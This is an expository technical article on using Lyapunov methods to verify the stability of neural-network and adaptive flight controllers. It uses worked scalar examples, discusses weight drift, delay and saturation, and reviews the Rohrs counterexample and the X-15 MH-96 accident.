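# Lyapunov stability methods for verifying neural-network controllers under cyber and physical faults

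## What does it mean for a loop with a neural controller to be stable?

Lyapunov stability methods are mathematical ways to show that a moving system will stay near a chosen state, or return to it, without working out every path it could take. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov presented them in his doctoral thesis in 1892. Engineers made little use of them until the Cold War, when aerospace guidance systems raised nonlinear problems that other methods could not handle.

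Researchers now apply the same techniques to controllers built from neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure fits to data. Dai, Landry and colleagues observed in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) that such controllers have done well on many kinds of robot but generally lack theoretical guarantees. A network can perform well in every trial and still send the machine off course from a starting state that nobody tried. A stability proof covers a whole region of starting states.

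### Plant, controller and feedback

Control engineers call the physical system, such as an aircraft, the plant. Its state is the set of numbers, such as angles and speeds, that describes its condition at one moment. Sensors measure the state, the controller turns the measurement into a command, and actuators such as motors or control surfaces carry out the command. This changes the state, which the sensors measure again. The plant and controller together form the closed loop.

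Digital controllers work in steps, so we count time in steps. The state at step k is x(k), and the command is u(k). The plant turns the state and command into the next state, x(k+1). Because the controller computes u(k) from x(k), the closed loop is a single map F from each state to the next, x(k+1) = F(x(k)). Stability is a property of F, so we cannot determine it from the network alone.

Feedback is also the reason that small errors matter. An image classifier that mislabels one photograph does not alter the next photograph, whereas a controller's error moves the plant, and the plant's new state is the controller's next input. Take a plant with one state variable,

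x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k),

and a target of x = 0. Without any command, a deviation from the target grows by 20% at every step. The command u = −0.7x turns the loop into x(k+1) = 0.5x(k), so the deviation halves. Now suppose that a badly trained network outputs −0.1x instead. At x = 0.01 its command is wrong by only 0.006, which would hardly show up in a test of the network's accuracy. But the loop has become x(k+1) = 1.1x(k). After 48 steps the state has reached about 0.97 and the error in the command about 0.58, roughly a hundred times what it was, although the network itself has not changed.

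That network had learned the wrong law, but a network that fits its training data well can also fail in operation. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows this for imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's recorded commands. The paper constructs a family of problems in which the plant is stable by itself and the expert's behaviour is smooth and deterministic. For this family, any learning method that returns a smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in operation that exceed the best achievable error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

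The construction involves two possible plants, each with an expert that stabilises it but not the other. The demonstrations do not give enough information to tell the plants apart. Sending zero commands would keep either plant stable but would imitate the expert poorly, and a learner that imitates well destabilises one of the two plants. In a simulation of such a plant, zero commands gave larger errors than the learned policies at first and smaller errors later.

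This theorem concerns worst cases. A learner that knows the plant's dynamics can avoid the problem, and so can ordinary imitation if the expert's trajectories spread widely enough. The theorem also does not cover policies that are non-smooth, use more than the current state, or randomise in a strongly state-dependent way. Still, it means that low error on training data is weak evidence that the loop is stable.

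### Lyapunov's conditions

A pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still, and one can conclude that it will come to rest without solving for its motion. Lyapunov's idea was to do the same with any function that behaves like energy, whether or not it has a physical meaning. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, collected the versions of his theorems that apply to systems moving in steps. Let the target be x = 0, with F(0) = 0, so that a system at the target stays there. Such a resting state is an equilibrium. A continuous function V is a Lyapunov function on a region D around the target if

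- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in D;
- V(F(x)) − V(x) ≤ 0 for every x in D.

The theorem also requires F to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any point, the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Common network types meet this condition.

The proof uses the region around the target where V(x) ≤ c. If V never rises, a state that starts in this region cannot leave it. Lowering c shrinks the region, and a small enough c makes it fit within any given positive distance of the target.

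This establishes stability in the basic sense, meaning that for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that a trajectory starting within δ of the target stays within ε forever. The trajectory may never reach the target. For example, with u = −0.2x the scalar loop becomes x(k+1) = x(k), so the loop is stable but the controller does not reduce the initial deviation.

Under asymptotic stability, trajectories that start close enough to the target stay close and also converge to it. This is guaranteed if V strictly decreases everywhere in D except at the target. Global asymptotic stability requires convergence from every starting state. To prove it, V must strictly decrease everywhere except at the target and must also grow without limit as x moves away. Without that growth, a state could drift off to infinity while V kept falling. It follows, as Bof and colleagues note, that a globally asymptotically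 stable equilibrium is the system's only equilibrium.

If V never increases but stays constant in places, LaSalle's theorem shows that a trajectory confined to a closed, bounded region approaches the largest set within those places that the system can stay in forever. If that set contains only the target, the trajectory converges to it. A converse theorem shows that if F is smooth enough and trajectories near the target converge to it exponentially fast, a Lyapunov function exists near the target. A failed search for V therefore does not show that a loop is unstable, because the search may have covered the wrong kind of function.

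Authors use the term "Lyapunov stable" differently, and the difference matters. Dai and colleagues use it for a loop whose trajectories converge to the target. *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, a study by Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues of neural flight control for NASA's F-15 research aircraft, uses it for the basic property that the state stays near the target, even if it never converges.

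### A loop with a limited actuator

Real actuators have limits. Suppose that the actuator in the scalar loop can deliver only commands between −1 and 1, so that the control law is −0.7x clipped to that range. A very small neural network represents this law exactly. It needs two ReLU units, a common building block whose output is max(0, z) for an input z:

u = 1 − max(0, 0.7x + 1) + max(0, 0.7x − 1).

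At x = 0 the terms sum to 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and at x = 2 they sum to 1 − 2.4 + 0.4 = −1, which is the clipped value. Dai and colleagues clamp the outputs of their much larger networks to the actuator limits in the same way.

Try V(x) = x². As long as |x| is at most 10/7, or about 1.43, the clip has no effect. The state halves and V falls to a quarter of its value at each step. For larger positive x the command sticks at −1, and

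x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 1.

The new state is still positive, and it is smaller than the old one exactly when 0.2x(k) < 1, that is, x(k) < 5. Negative states behave symmetrically, so V strictly decreases whenever 0 < |x| < 5. At x = 5 the full command cancels the plant's growth and the state stays put. Above 5 the distance from 5 grows by 20% a step. A trajectory that starts at 4 falls to 3.8, then 3.56, reaches 1.42 after seven steps and halves at each step after that. One that starts at 6 reaches 8.58 after seven steps.

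The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop returns to its target. In this loop it is |x| < 5. The target is asymptotically stable, but not globally, because the loop has two other equilibria at 5 and −5.

Further training would not enlarge this region, because from any state at or above 5, even the strongest permitted command leaves the next state at 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5 or higher. *Null Controllability* (Hu and Lin, 2001) treats the general problem for discrete-time linear systems, where limited actuators may be able to steer only some of the states to the target. A controller's region of attraction always lies inside that set, as *Ball on a beam* (2010) explains for an unstable continuous-time plant. *Global stabilization of linear systems with bounds on the feedback* (2016) shows that a continuous-time linear plant with limited commands can be globally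 stabilised only if it has no exponentially growing motion of its own. The factor of 1.2 in the example produces the same kind of growth when no command is applied.

Lyapunov's indirect method, which Bof and colleagues also present, is a quicker test but gives much less information. It replaces F by its linear approximation at the target, which is a matrix. The matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the state along particular directions. If they all have magnitude below 1, the target is asymptotically stable. The scalar loop has the single factor 0.5, so it passes. It would also pass with an actuator limit of 0.01, for which the region of attraction is only |x| < 0.05. Calling a neural controller "locally stable" is therefore of little practical use unless the region of attraction is also given.

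Dai and colleagues attach one by means of the bowls described above. They require V to fall by at least a fixed fraction at each step,

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ −εV(x(k)),

for every state other than the target in a set S where V is at most some level ρ. Every trajectory that starts in S then converges to the target exponentially fast, so S lies within the region of attraction. In the scalar loop, choose ρ = 16, which means |x| ≤ 4. The slowest decrease occurs at the edge, where V falls from 16 to 14.44, so the condition holds with ε = 0.0975. As ρ approaches 25 the guaranteed fraction shrinks to nothing. A region certified in this way is thus smaller than the true one, and with several state variables there is usually a further loss, since the level sets of a chosen V seldom have the same shape as the region of attraction. Checking the inequality took a line of algebra here; for a network of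 realistic size it takes a computer.

### Stability under disturbance

So far nothing has pushed the plant except the controller. Wind, sensor noise and errors in the model all act as a further input d(k), and under a disturbance that never stops, convergence to the exact target is usually too much to ask. In the unclipped range the scalar loop becomes x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + d(k). If |d| never exceeds a bound b, repeated substitution gives

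|x(k)| ≤ 0.5^k |x(0)| + 2b.

The first term decays and the second remains, so the state approaches the band |x| ≤ 2b. This property is called ultimate boundedness, and the ultimate bound is the size of the neighbourhood that the error enters and then stays in. Here, any number above 2b is an ultimate bound.

Input-to-state stability, which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, turns this pattern into a general definition. In the discrete-time form that Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues (2023) give in *Input-to-State Stability in Probability*, a system has the property if

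|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + γ(largest |d|)

for every starting state and every bounded disturbance. The function β increases with the initial deviation and falls to zero as k grows, while γ is zero at zero and strictly increasing. An ultimate bound may hold for one level of disturbance only. Input-to-state stability is stronger, because it ties the size of the final neighbourhood to the size of the disturbance at every level. Olucak and Cunis (2026), in *Input-to-state Stable Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Realtime Feasibility*, state the relation between the concepts: such a system is asymptotically stable when the disturbance is absent or dies away, and ultimately bounded when the disturbance is merely bounded.

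A Lyapunov function can prove this property as well, provided that its decrease outweighs a term that depends on d. With V = x² in the unclipped loop,

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) = −0.75x² + xd + d² ≤ −0.5x² + 2d².

The right-hand side is negative whenever |x| > 2|d|, which recovers the band found above.

The clipped loop is not input-to-state stable in this full sense. *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (2024) points out that an undisturbed system with this property is globally asymptotically stable, and the clipped loop is not, because it has equilibria at ±5. It can still satisfy a regional version of the property, in which both the states and the disturbances come from bounded sets. *Combining Robust Control and Machine Learning for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2023) uses a definition of this kind. For disturbances of at most 0.1, the clipped loop brings every state with |x|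 < 4.5 towards the band |x| ≤ 0.2. If |x| is between 4.5 and 5, a persistent disturbance away from zero can prevent the state from returning.

The ordinary stability guarantee requires the disturbance to be bounded. Culbertson and colleagues show that it fails under Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. At each step the noise has some fixed probability, perhaps tiny, of pushing the state out of any given bounded set, so the probability of staying inside forever is zero. They therefore use a weaker property, in which the inequality holds with a chosen probability over a finite number of steps. They also consider the ordinary guarantee often highly conservative, because it has to cover the worst disturbance at every moment. For a flight of known length, a guarantee with a small, explicit probability of failure may well be more useful.

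### Fixed and online-learning networks

Zhang and Li (2019) write in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* that static analysis may be possible for a network trained only during development, because its weights are fixed and it behaves deterministically. They add that a network that keeps learning while the plant is running needs checks at run time.

For a fixed network, F is a fixed map. The proof must give a function V and a region, and show that V decreases throughout the region with the exact network that will be deployed. Retraining the network changes F, so the new network must be checked again.

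An online-learning network changes F as it runs. Its weights w(k) follow a learning rule driven by the plant's behaviour, so the state of the whole loop is the pair of x and w. A proof must show that the plant's error converges or is ultimately bounded, and also that the weights themselves do not run away in the meantime. Approving each version of the network separately is not sufficient, as a plant with two state variables shows. Let the closed loop alternate between the matrices

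A = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5] and B = [0.5, 0; 2, 0.5],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so either one, left in place, brings the state to zero. Alternating between them multiplies the state by about 4.5 every two steps along one direction. A learning rule that moved the weights back and forth between two individually stable controllers could do the same thing, which is why proofs for learning controllers generally put the weight errors inside V along with the state.

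NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, which Liu and colleagues studied, contained networks of both kinds. A pretrained network supplied baseline estimates of the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, the coefficients that describe how forces and moments respond to its motion and its control surfaces. An online network learned the difference between those estimates and values identified in flight. Liu and colleagues considered traditional verification techniques "practically useless" for online adaptive systems. That may be overstated, since they were proposing an alternative, but nobody can examine weights before they have been learned. Their alternative included a monitor that tracks whether the network's learning converges. Convergence of the learning does not imply that the aircraft is stable, or vice versa.

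### Verification, validation and faults

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, usually on a model, while validation means showing that it does what is needed in its real conditions of use. The argument above verifies that the scalar loop returns to zero from every |x| < 5. Validation would have to establish that 1.2 is the right factor for the real plant and that the plant will start within that range. If the true factor were 1.3, the boundary would lie at 3.33, and a state of 4 would diverge even though the proof is correct for a factor of 1.2.

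The literature often merges verification and validation under the abbreviation V&V, so the label alone doesn't show what a study tested. Liu and colleagues present their method as validation, but demonstrate it on data from a high-fidelity F-15 simulator rather than the aircraft itself. Dai and colleagues approximate the plant's dynamics with a neural network. Their certificates hold for that approximation, and carry over to a real pendulum or quadrotor only as far as the approximation is accurate.

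Faults can make the machine differ even more from its model. A physical fault is damage or a malfunction in an actuator, a sensor or the plant's structure. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, the left stabilator, a tail surface that moves as a whole to control the aircraft, locked at +3 degrees five seconds into a run of about ten seconds. A cyber fault is the loss, delay or corruption of data or computation. It may be accidental, as when a network drops a message, or deliberate. Zhang and Li cite a demonstration in which outsiders remotely hijacked autonomous vehicles.

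Damage to an actuator or an airframe changes how the plant responds to a command. A cyber fault can leave the plant intact but break the assumption that u(k) is computed from the true, current x(k). The distinction is less clear for sensors, because a broken sensor and a falsified reading can give the controller the same wrong number. The two cases differ in the error bound a proof may assume. An engineer can estimate a worn sensor's largest likely error from test records. An attacker may pick the most damaging value that the data channel will carry, so past errors are a poor guide to the next one.

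A single event can also disable several components at once, which is called common cause failure. Many of the 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 that Zhang and Li reviewed dealt with fault tolerance, but none focused on defence against common cause failure.

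## How can a controller that keeps learning be proved stable, and when does the proof fail?

An example with one state variable and one unknown weight is enough to show how a proof works when the Lyapunov function V includes the weight errors. Most of this literature uses continuous time, so dx/dt replaces the step from x(k) to x(k+1), and V must satisfy dV/dt ≤ 0. From here on, k stands for a feedback gain.

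### The standard argument

Let the plant be

dx/dt = Wφ(x) + u + d.

Here φ is a known function and W is a constant that the designer does not know, while u and d are the command and the disturbance as before. The controller keeps an estimate Ŵ of the weight and applies

u = −kx − Ŵφ(x),

with k > 0. The last term would cancel Wφ(x) exactly if the estimate were right. With a weight error W̃ = W − Ŵ, the closed loop is

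dx/dt = −kx + W̃φ(x) + d.

Now take

V = x²/2 + W̃²/(2γ),

where γ is a positive number. Since W is constant, W̃ changes at the rate −dŴ/dt, and differentiating V gives

dV/dt = −kx² + xd + W̃[φ(x)x − (1/γ)dŴ/dt].

The term with W̃ is the difficulty, because nobody knows its sign. But the designer can make the bracket zero without knowing W̃, by choosing the learning law

dŴ/dt = γφ(x)x.

This leaves dV/dt = −kx² + xd, where γ is the learning rate in the law. The law comes from the proof, so engineers call such laws Lyapunov-derived.

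Without a disturbance, V never rises, so |x| never exceeds √(2V(0)) and |W̃| never exceeds √(2γV(0)). By LaSalle's theorem, x also converges to zero, but Ŵ may not converge to W. If φ(0) = 0, the loop can rest at x = 0 with a wrong estimate, since no error remains to drive a correction.

### Drift under a persistent disturbance

If the disturbance d has magnitude at most b, −kx² + xd is certain to be negative only when |x| > b/k. Closer to the target, V may rise, and the inequality then does not limit W̃.

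Suppose that W = 1, φ(x) = x, k = 0.5 and γ = 1. Without learning the loop is dx/dt = 0.5x + d, which diverges, so the controller needs an estimate above 0.5. Write g = k + Ŵ − W for the net feedback. Under a constant disturbance x settles near d/g, while Ŵ rises at the rate x², which is never negative. Together these give dg/dt ≈ d²/g², and hence

g(t)³ ≈ g(0)³ + 3d²t.

Suppose d = 0.5 and learning has already brought Ŵ to 1.5, so that g = 1. After about 22 minutes, g reaches 10. Meanwhile, x falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so an engineer watching only the error would think the controller was improving.

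In the model this growth does no harm, because dx/dt = −gx + d is stable for every positive g. A real loop has some delay τ between measuring the state and moving the actuator. With the weight held at its current value, the delayed loop is stable only if

τ < arccos(1/K)/√(K² − 1), where K = k + Ŵ.

The loop tolerates a delay of up to 0.60 seconds at Ŵ = 1.5, but only 0.135 seconds at Ŵ = 10.5. If the actual delay is 0.2 seconds, the loop becomes unstable after about five minutes of drift. Halving the disturbance postpones the instability to about 21 minutes, so a 15-minute test would end before it appeared.

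### Damping the weights

The usual cure, sigma-modification, adds a term that pulls the estimate towards zero:

dŴ/dt = γφ(x)x − γσŴ, with σ > 0.

The same calculation as before now gives

dV/dt = −kx² + xd + σW̃Ŵ.

Because Ŵ = W − W̃, the product W̃Ŵ is at most W²/2 − W̃²/2. Likewise, xd is at most kx²/2 + b²/(2k). Therefore

dV/dt ≤ −(k/2)x² − (σ/2)W̃² + b²/(2k) + σW²/2 ≤ −αV + c,

where α is the smaller of k and γσ, and c = b²/(2k) + σW²/2. Whenever V exceeds c/α it falls. Any number above √(2c/α) is thus an ultimate bound for x, and the weight error has an ultimate bound as well. In the example, with σ = 0.02 and d = 0.5, the weight stops rising at about 2.7, where the loop still tolerates a delay of 0.42 seconds.

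The drawback of damping is that c stays above zero even without a disturbance. In the example, the loop without a disturbance settles at x = ±0.1 instead of zero, because the damping keeps shrinking the weight and the learning law can counteract this only while x is nonzero. A smaller σ reduces this offset but lets the weight grow larger under a disturbance. The guaranteed bound, √(2c/α), is also loose. It equals 1 here, ten times the actual offset, and the designer needs an upper limit on |W| to compute it.

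Two variants reduce the offset. In e-modification, the damping is also proportional to |x|, so it fades near the target. Projection leaves the learning law unchanged until the weights reach a preset limit, then stops them from crossing it. This removes the offset provided that the true weights lie inside the limit, but a limit that is too tight rules out the correct controller.

### From one weight to a network

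In a real plant the unknown term is some function f(x) and not a multiple of a known one. A network with fixed features φ and adjustable output weights W can represent it as

f(x) = Wφ(x) + ε(x),

where W and φ are now lists and ε is the error that remains with the best possible weights. The learning law keeps its form, with each weight multiplied by its own feature. The approximation error enters exactly where d did, so it too can make undamped weights drift, even in perfectly calm air.

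As Shin (2005), in *Neural Network Based Adaptive Control for Nonlinear Dynamic Regimes*, explains, networks can approximate smooth functions on a compact set, that is, a closed and bounded one. A limit on ε therefore holds only for, say, |x| ≤ R. This makes the argument look circular, because the proof needs the limit on ε to show that x stays in the region, and needs x to stay in the region to use the limit. The way out is to notice that V ≤ R²/2 implies |x| ≤ R. If c/α is below R²/2, V is falling at that level and cannot cross it. So the trajectory stays inside if V(0) also starts below the level, which means

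x(0)² + W̃(0)²/γ < R².

Poor initial weights shrink the set of starting states that the proof covers. With R = 2, a learning rate of γ = 1 and an initial weight error of 1.9, the proof covers only |x(0)| < 0.62. Raising γ to 100 extends this to |x(0)| < 1.99, so faster learning has a clear advantage in theory.

Shin used Lyapunov theorems to prove stability for controllers with radial basis function networks, whose features are fixed bumps spread over the state space, and for controllers with networks that have one adjustable hidden layer. Shin also tested such controllers in simulations of an F-15 research aircraft and the FQM-117B, a small unmanned aircraft.

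An adjustable hidden layer breaks the cancellation in the basic argument. Let the network be Wφ(Mx), with inner weight M, estimate M̂ and error M̃ = M − M̂. Expanding the difference between the ideal output and the actual one gives

Wφ(Mx) − Ŵφ(M̂x) = W̃φ(M̂x) + Ŵφ′(M̂x)M̃x + r.

Each of the first two terms on the right is proportional to one weight error, so suitable learning laws cancel them in dV/dt. Those laws are close to backpropagation, the standard way to train a network. The remainder r contains products and higher powers of the weight errors. It acts as a disturbance that grows with the errors, so a fixed bound b no longer holds for it.

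Frank Lewis, Aydin Yesildirek and Kai Liu dealt with this for robot arms in 1996. They added correction terms to backpropagation and a stabilising signal to the command, and proved that even without prior training, the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. A larger feedback gain makes the error bound smaller. Their proof, like the one above, gives an ultimate bound but does not show that the weights become correct.

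In deeper networks, the same difficulty recurs at every layer, and each layer adds its own remainder term. In 2022 Warren Dixon's group at the University of Florida published Lyapunov-derived update laws for every layer of a deep network, and later extended the approach to residual and recurrent networks. Elkins and Fahimi (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Techniques for Online Adaptation of Deep Neural Networks in Dynamical Systems*, note that earlier update laws for the inner and outer layers rely on projection to stabilise the weights.

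Elkins and Fahimi took a simpler route. They train the whole network beforehand and then adjust only the last layer during operation, on the assumption that the earlier layers still supply suitable features. If e is the network's prediction error, their law moves the last layer so that the output changes at the rate

−k₁√|e| sign(e) + z, where dz/dt = −k₂ sign(e).

By the theorem, e reaches zero in finite time if the gains k₁ and k₂ are suitable, the second derivative of the target signal is bounded, and the rate of change of the network's input is known. In the simulation, a network learned the motion of an oscillator with a parameter of 1 and was then tested on one with a parameter of 1.5. The fixed network predicted the new motion poorly, and the online law restored its accuracy. When noise corrupts the input's rate of change, the theory underlying the online law generally gives only an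 ultimate bound.

This result concerns how well the network predicts, whereas Dixon's and Lewis's groups proved results about the plant's tracking error, the quantity a pilot would care about. Using the last-layer law in a controller still requires showing that the loop remains stable while the predictions converge.

### Dynamics that the model leaves out

All these proofs assume that the plant has the structure written in the model. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed how little it takes to break that assumption. Their designer believes that the plant is

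dy/dt = −y + 2u.

In the true plant the command first passes through a fast, well-damped lag. The plant receives v instead of u, where

d²v/dt² + 30 dv/dt + 229v = 229u.

When u is constant, the signal v settles to it within about half a second, so most engineers would leave this lag out of the model. The controller applies u = k_y·y + k_r·r, where r is the reference input, and adjusts both gains to make y follow a reference model, which describes the desired response. The gains start at k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14.

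Every negative k_y is safe in the simple model, but a standard stability test shows that a fixed k_y below about −17.0 makes the loop unstable in the true plant. The learning law does not include this limit.

| Reference r | Disturbance on the output | Result in the simulations of Rohrs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
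| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | output appears to settle while k_y drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | output settles for a long time while k_y drifts, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second the true plant's response lags the command by half a cycle, so a correction at that frequency adds to the error. The learning law multiplies the error by a measured signal and integrates the product. If the error and the signal oscillate at the same frequency, their product can have a nonzero average, which makes the gain grow steadily. In the first run the loop failed while both gains were still well inside the linearised system's stable range, so checking them against that range would have given no warning.

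The runs with a constant disturbance and with one at 8 radians per second show the same drift as the scalar example. Rohrs and colleagues report that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, as the formula for g(t)³ also predicts. They tried disturbances at several frequencies with constant references, and the algorithms withstood none of them. Filtering the output or the error did not help.

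Rohrs and colleagues concluded in their 1983 report that the existing adaptive control algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods. In the 1985 version, they accepted the algorithms where a backup controller known to be stable, or another safeguard, could take over. The simulations support the milder 1985 conclusion. They show that a stability proof for an exact model does not by itself guarantee any margin for differences between the model and the real system, but they cover only particular algorithms, without weight damping or projection.

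### Inputs that carry too little information

Karl Johan Åström, an adaptive control researcher at Lund, offered a different explanation in a commentary published with the paper. A constant reference does not contain enough information to determine two gains. If r = 2 and y is also 2, the plant needs u = 1, and every pair with k_y + k_r = 0.5 supplies it. The starting pair nearly satisfies this equation, and the unstable pair k_y = −17.5, k_r = 18 satisfies it exactly. A small disturbance can push the gains along the line k_y + k_r = 0.5 without much effect on the output, until they reach unstable values.

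Control theorists call an input persistently exciting if it keeps varying in enough independent ways to determine the weights. A single sinusoid is enough to determine two gains. Åström added that the input must be low enough in frequency to avoid the unmodelled lag and large enough to outweigh noise. Where the operator cannot guarantee such an input, his rule was "don't fit a model to bad data", and he suggested monitoring the excitation and either adding small test signals or switching the learning off.

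Rohrs and colleagues accepted that excitation can help but not that it solves the problem. The sinusoid that destabilised their first run counts as exciting by the usual measure. Even with a good input, the loop may tolerate only an extremely small modelling error. Excitation can also be impractical, since an aircraft in steady cruise supplies little of it and few operators would want to shake the aircraft continuously so that its controller can learn. Larger networks increase the difficulty because each additional weight needs more varied data.

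*Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, a later paper by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose states the controller can measure. The proof relies on the loop having the properties of a linear system when the weight reaches its limit. The method also removes a restriction on the plant's starting state. It covers a substantial class of plants, but not a nonlinear aircraft with some unmeasured states.

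### Learning rate and delay

The proof for a network favoured a high learning rate, and the basic Lyapunov argument sets no upper limit on γ. A delay does. Take the simplest unknown term, a constant force, so that φ(x) = 1. The loop is then

dx/dt = W + u, with u = −kx − Ŵ and dŴ/dt = γx.

This is an ordinary proportional-integral controller, and γ is its integral gain. With a delay in the command, the largest tolerated delay is

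τ = arctan(kω/γ)/ω, where ω² = [k² + √(k⁴ + 4γ²)]/2.

For k = 1, the delay margin is 0.71 seconds at γ = 1, 0.097 seconds at γ = 10 and 0.010 seconds at γ = 100. At high rates it is close to k/γ, so learning ten times as fast cuts the margin to about a tenth. In the model without delay, the Lyapunov function decreases at all three rates, so it doesn't reveal this difference. A designer has to derive the margin separately. Dydek set out to do this for delay, unmodelled dynamics and saturation in *Guaranteed margins and performance for an adaptive flight control system*.

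Nguyen and Jacklin (2010) studied these problems in *Stability, Convergence, and Verification and Validation Challenges of Neural Net Adaptive Flight Control*, after NASA had flown a learning network on an F-15. They analysed the stability and convergence of the neural learning law and how unmodelled dynamics affect it, and argued that adaptive control needs this understanding before it can become a more mature technology. They also proposed improvements to the learning law and the controller's architecture that draw on optimal estimation.

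Least squares is the simplest estimator of that kind. It chooses the weights that best fit all the measurements so far. For one weight, its learning rate p satisfies

1/p(t) = 1/p(0) + ∫φ² dt,

so the rate falls as informative data accumulate. This eases the conflict with delay, but if damage changes W abruptly, an estimator with a long history will respond slowly unless the designer resets it or makes it discount old data.

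Nguyen's optimal control modification deals with the conflict by changing the damping. It derives the learning law from an optimisation problem that minimises tracking error but does not require the error to reach zero. In the scalar loop the law becomes

dŴ/dt = γφ(x)[x − νφ(x)Ŵ/k],

where the positive number ν sets the amount of damping. At very high learning rates the bracket stays close to zero, so φŴ ≈ kx/ν and the command approaches

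u = −k(1 + 1/ν)x.

This is linear feedback with a fixed gain that does not depend on γ. For the constant-force plant with k = 1 and ν = 0.5, the gain is 3, and the loop tolerates a delay of about 0.52 seconds even when learning is extremely fast. In the same limit, sigma-modification gives φŴ ≈ φ²x/σ, so its gain still grows with the size of the features.

The modified controller is less accurate, because the constant force W now leaves a permanent offset of W/3 that the unmodified law would have removed. Whether that is acceptable depends on the task. A damaged airliner can fly slightly off its commanded angle, but an oscillation that grows because of a delay may destroy it.

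### Saturated actuators

When the actuator reaches its limit, the plant receives less than the controller commands. Write Δ for the difference between the delivered and the commanded value. The closed loop becomes

dx/dt = −kx + W̃φ(x) + d + Δ,

and the learning law treats the effect of Δ as if the weights were wrong. Return to the example with W = 1 and φ(x) = x, and limit the actuator to ±1. From x = 0.95 the full command is barely enough, and the state needs about 2.3 seconds to fall to 0.5. In that time the weight rises by about 1.5 if γ = 1 and by about 150 if γ = 100. The increase has no effect while the actuator is at its limit. Afterwards it remains in the controller, and in the faster case it cuts the tolerated delay to about 0.01 seconds.

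The remedy is to simulate the effect of the limit and subtract it from the state before learning. Let x_Δ obey dx_Δ/dt = −kx_Δ + Δ, and let z = x − x_Δ. Then z satisfies the original equation without Δ, so the law dŴ/dt = γφ(x)z restores the proof for z and the weights. Shin uses a related technique, pseudo-control hedging, which shifts the reference model by the missing part of the command so that the network does not adapt to limits on the actuator's position or speed. Neither method increases the force the actuator can apply, so x_Δ, and with it the real state x = z + x_Δ, can still grow without bound if the plant is unstable and starts too far from equilibrium.

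Rate limits are harder to handle. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) inserts a filter that keeps the command within its magnitude and rate limits. The filter adds a lag to the plant, much like the one Rohrs and colleagues used, so the controller needs a different design to account for the lag.

### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967 an X-15, an experimental rocket aircraft, broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. It was the only one of the three X-15s with the MH-96, an adaptive controller made by Minneapolis-Honeywell. The MH-96 adjusted a single gain for each axis of rotation, using neither a neural network nor a Lyapunov-derived law. Its gain computer filtered the control signal around 0.5 hertz, where designers expected instability to appear. It raised the gain when the oscillation there was below a threshold and lowered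 it when the oscillation was above. The aircraft therefore flew close to the highest gain that seemed stable.

This worked well for most of the programme. According to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, pilots generally rated the aircraft as good as or better than the two X-15s with fixed gains, especially during re-entry. NASA's review, *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), drew on 65 flights and reported similar benefits, but also divergent motions when the gain was above its critical value and the actuators saturated.

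Dydek and colleagues reconstructed the accident from the radio transcript. An electrical disturbance at 85,000 feet slightly degraded control. By the time the aircraft peaked at 266,000 feet, its heading had drifted 15 degrees to the right. It then entered a spin at Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet into an inverted dive, but the MH-96 began a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that prevented further recovery. Barshi, Statler and Orr report in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that the oscillation began at 10:34:37, with the control surfaces swinging through their full travel at maximum speed. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later.

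Dydek and colleagues tested an explanation by simulating the aircraft with a model of the MH-96 and, 80 seconds into the flight, cutting the effectiveness of the right-hand elevator/aileron surface by 80%. The simulation reproduced the heading drift, the spinning dive and the limit cycle, but not Adams's recovery from the spin or the excessive wing-rocking that preceded the drift. The assumed failure could therefore have caused much of what happened, but the simulation does not prove that it did.

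They then switched to a controller that added a Lyapunov-derived adaptive part to a baseline design for ten flight conditions. It subtracted the effect of saturation before learning and damped the weights only when they exceeded a known limit. With the same 80% loss, it completed the manoeuvre with nearly normal performance, although the right-hand surface's maximum effect had dropped from that of 30 degrees of healthy deflection to that of 6, and the commands were at or near their limits for long periods.

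Dydek and colleagues conclude that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe. Their evidence is too narrow to support this conclusion, because they simulated only one failure on one model. The new controller also measured more of the aircraft's motion and included integral action, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the Lyapunov-derived law. The stability analysis linearises the dynamics around the commanded trajectory, so it provides little evidence about an aircraft that is already spinning. Their longer 2010 article on the accident more fairly describes the exercise as an examination of "how and what if" scenarios.

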